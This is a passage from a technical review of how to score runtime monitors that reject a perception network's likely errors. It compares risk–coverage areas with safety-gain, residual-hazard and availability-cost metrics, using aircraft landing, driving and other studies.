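Both monitors work with the same network, and P ranks more pairs of right and wrong outputs correctly. But Q has the better (lower) AURC, because the network is wrong on the first image P accepts, so P's selective risk starts at 100%.

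The last column is the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. Generalized risk counts accepted errors as a share of all images instead of accepted images, so P's first error adds only 20%. The area is the share of all images that are undetected errors, averaged over every level of coverage. For a network with accuracy a, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

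A lower AUGRC is better. An accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.90 give an AUGRC of 0.036. A network with 95% accuracy and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 give 0.011, so a better network can more than make up for a worse monitor. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always improves AUGRC, but it does not always improve AURC.

The difference in weighting is larger on real test sets. With 10,000 images, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

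On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a system that had a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better than another system, but had a worse AURC. A few of its 446 errors caused this, on images that were ambiguous or incorrectly labeled. AURC can therefore magnify mistakes in the labels, which is a concern on a runway if the instrument that supplies the true position is sometimes wrong. Traub and colleagues also compared 13 scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

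Later papers use both metrics. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports AUGRC alongside accuracy for classifiers under attack, and finds that higher accuracy doesn't reliably come with a lower AUGRC. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC and notes that two common ways of calculating the area can give different winners. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) uses AURC for its main results and reaches the same conclusions with AUGRC.

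Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC, which is AURC minus its value for a perfect ordering. They chose it because it gives more weight to confident errors, and an analyst never reviews a malicious app that the classifier confidently calls safe. The two metrics ranked their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

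Their argument is weaker for a taxiing aircraft, which has to accept nearly every image to keep moving. AURC gives confident errors extra weight by emphasising low coverage, where the monitor rejects almost every image. AUGRC reduces this emphasis but still averages over levels of coverage that the aircraft would never use. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC limited to the relevant range of coverage.

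Both metrics depend on the choice of label. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* extends AURC to a mix of familiar and novel inputs and counts every accepted novel input as a failure. Under that rule, a monitor that accepts a correct distance estimate in unfamiliar rain would get a worse score.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Risk–coverage metrics treat a rejection as free of danger. Guerin and colleagues object that a rejection can itself reduce safety, as when their drone gave up a good landing zone, and that it can stop the system from doing its job. They therefore keep safety and usefulness separate. For each test case, the *safety return* S adds up the safety rewards from that moment to the end of the run, and the *mission return* M does the same for progress on the task. Averages over the test cases give three metrics:

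- **Safety gain:** S with the monitor, minus S without it
- **Residual hazard:** S with perfect perception, minus S with the monitor
- **Availability cost:** M without the monitor, minus M with it

For example, suppose an evaluator simulates 100 taxi runs. S is −1 if the aircraft leaves the runway and 0 otherwise, and M is the share of the planned time that the aircraft spends taxiing. Without a monitor, ten aircraft leave the runway after 60% of the planned time. The monitor stops eight of them at the halfway point and misses the other two. It also stops 30 of the 90 good runs halfway. The safety gain is 0.08 and the residual hazard is 0.02. The average of M falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so the availability cost is about 0.16.

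Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the danger that the network's errors cause without a monitor. Accidents that happen even with perfect perception cancel out of this sum. The safety gain can be negative if the alarms cause more harm than they prevent.

Calculating these returns requires a simulator or some other way to predict what would have happened. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

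If each image stands alone, the metrics become simple counts. Safety gain is the share of all images that are errors the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share that are errors it accepts, and availability cost is the share that are correct outputs it rejects. The invented runway test, with its 40 true positives, 10 false negatives and 38 false positives among 1,000 images, gives 0.040, 0.010 and 0.038. A reader can also recover the usual rates:

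detection rate = gain / (gain + hazard)

false-alarm rate = cost / (1 − gain − hazard)

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used these shares to test three monitors for their runway-finding network. A design-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The other two are the novelty and output monitors from the earlier comparison of test mixes. An alarm from any of the three rejects the image.

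Their first experiment used the 2,212 unaltered test images, which show 79 runways. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
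| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Output | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and output | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three single monitors have almost the same safety gain, but the rates show that only the output monitor is clearly better than chance. The novelty monitor's two rates are almost equal, and with about 450 errors in the test, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be luck.

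All three monitors together catch nearly half of the errors. Their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, from which Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. But this doesn't show that each monitor specialises in a different kind of error, because monitors with the same detection rates that raised alarms independently would have a combined gain of about 0.102, slightly more than the actual 0.097. As the last column shows, the three monitors reject 41% of the images, but the error rate among the rest falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

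### When gain and cost add up to one

For their second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The table shows the strongest level.

| Alteration | Network error rate | Novelty: safety gain | Novelty: availability cost | Novelty: images rejected | Output: detection rate | Output: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 0.605 | 0.395 | 100% | 34% | 25% |
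| Defocus blur | 62% | 0.616 | 0.384 | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog | 29% | 0.281 | 0.666 | 95% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 0.284 | 0.433 | 72% | 20% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 0.816 | 0.184 | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under heavy noise, the monitor rejected every image. Safety gain and cost together make up the share of images rejected, and here they add up to 1. The safety gain of 0.816 therefore equals the network's error rate, and an alarm that was always on would produce the same figures. Although this gain is far higher than the 0.041 on unaltered images, it doesn't show that the monitor is better at detecting errors under noise.

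The result shows that the novelty monitor detects heavy noise, extreme brightness and strong defocus blur, but not that it can distinguish which of these images the network gets wrong. The results for fog and frosted blur, where the monitor let some images through, suggest that it can't. It flagged 96% of the errors and 94% of the correct outputs in fog, and 70% of the errors and 73% of the correct outputs under frosted blur.

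The weaker alterations also show that an image's unusualness, as measured by the monitor, was a poor guide to the network's errors. With the mildest noise, the monitor rejected nearly all the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. Medium-strength frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate to 39%, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without any blur.

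The output monitor did worse than chance under defocus blur and heavy noise, where it flagged a larger share of correct outputs than of errors. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images before the output monitor sees them. They also conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

### Counting only hazardous misperceptions

The landing study treats every error as equally dangerous. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored monitors twice, first on all objects that a car's detector missed and then only on misses that could be hazardous. For the second score, they considered a stopped car ahead and counted a miss only if the object was in a set region in front of the vehicle. Their own monitor learns readable rules about when to distrust the detector, based on weather, street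 type, time of day and image quality.

| Monitor | All misses: safety gain | All misses: availability cost | Hazardous misses: safety gain | Hazardous misses: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Learned rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

The detector missed something on at least 40% of the images, but only about 0.5% contained a hazardous miss. The rule-based monitor raised alarms on 3.2% of images under both labels. Just over half of these alarms were correct when every miss counted, but none were correct when only hazardous misses counted, so all of them then counted as lost availability.

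Salvi and colleagues emphasise that this monitor reduces availability only slightly. They attribute its small safety gain to limited room for improvement, since they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That may be true, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain of zero on hazardous misses without reducing availability at all. The test therefore provides no evidence that the monitor prevents hazards.

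The test is also small, with only about a dozen hazardous images. Safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same for every monitor tested on the same images, but here the sum varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The monitors' safety gains differ by about as much, so those differences are not a reliable basis for ranking.

The hazard label requires only one miss, far fewer than it takes to cause a closed-loop failure. In the scenario, the car's tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more. At the ten frames a second used in the study's safety calculation, those 14 misses last 1.4 seconds.

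### Who sets the weights

Counting only hazardous misses gives every other miss a weight of zero. Guerin and colleagues would set such weights through a mission reward, which the system's designers define, and a safety reward, which comes from the safety analysis. In their example of a car that reads road signs, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit, but a plain error count gives both mistakes the same weight.

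AURC has the same blind spot. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, point out that two systems can make equally many mistakes, in the same places in the order, and still differ greatly in the harm they do. They studied language models that can refuse to answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs C, the model should answer a question that has an answer only when its chance of being right is at least

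(L − C) / (1 + L)

With C at 2, the confidence threshold is 25% for a mistake with a penalty of 3 and 94% for one with a penalty of 50, so a single threshold can't suit both. Lei and colleagues estimated the penalties for mistakes by having language models compare questions in groups of four, but they had to choose the penalty for a refusal themselves.

The landing results show how much depends on such a choice. Let w be the cost of an accepted error, measured in correct outputs lost. The total cost per image is then

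w × residual hazard + availability cost

Rejecting every image is also an option, with a residual hazard of 0 and an availability cost of 0.798. The lowest-cost choice among the combinations that Dario and colleagues tested depends on w.

| Cost of an accepted error (w) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | No monitor |
| 1.7 to 3.9 | Output monitor |
| 3.9 to 4.7 | Design-domain and output monitors |
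| Above 4.7 | Reject every image |

Combining all three monitors gives the largest safety gain but never the lowest combined penalty for landing errors and lost images. Most people would consider a landing error far worse than five lost images, and with that weighting it is best not to use this network at all. The exact limits depend on the test set's 20% error rate and on counting each image separately, but the calculation still shows a weakness that is not visible in the safety gain of 0.097.

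### One number or several

A single area such as AUGRC is convenient for researchers comparing many methods without a particular use in mind, but it is hard to translate into operation. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmap information helped detect a classifier's errors. For one network at the Vietnamese hospitals, the AURC was 0.415 without this information and 0.427 with it, values that few readers could interpret. They also found that keeping only the half of the network's positive findings with the largest confidence margin reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%. Most readers can judge whether this reduction is worth losing half of the findings.

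A monitor with a better area can also perform worse at a particular threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a risk–coverage curve that counts only errors on classes marked as critical. It notes that a method can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet be worse than its rivals at 80%, where the operator wants to use it. Herzog and colleagues therefore add metrics for a fixed workload, such as the share of a month's errors that fall among the 400 apps with the most uncertain classifications. They advise choosing metrics according to the failure that an operator can least tolerate.

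A single number is more useful if it comes from explicit penalties. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues converted everything their robot monitors did into resets per completed task. They made 15 comparisons between a monitor and never intervening. The monitors did better in 61 of 75 results on detection and timing metrics, but in none of the 15 results on resets per completed task.

They also checked whether this depended on the value they had assigned to time. They valued the time of a typical successful run at 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and across that range the monitor that counts time without movement still lost more than it saved on the main test. When the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery instead of a reset, the net loss fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor became clearly worthwhile on the two main tests. On a harder test, where 34% of runs failed, one monitor did save resets.
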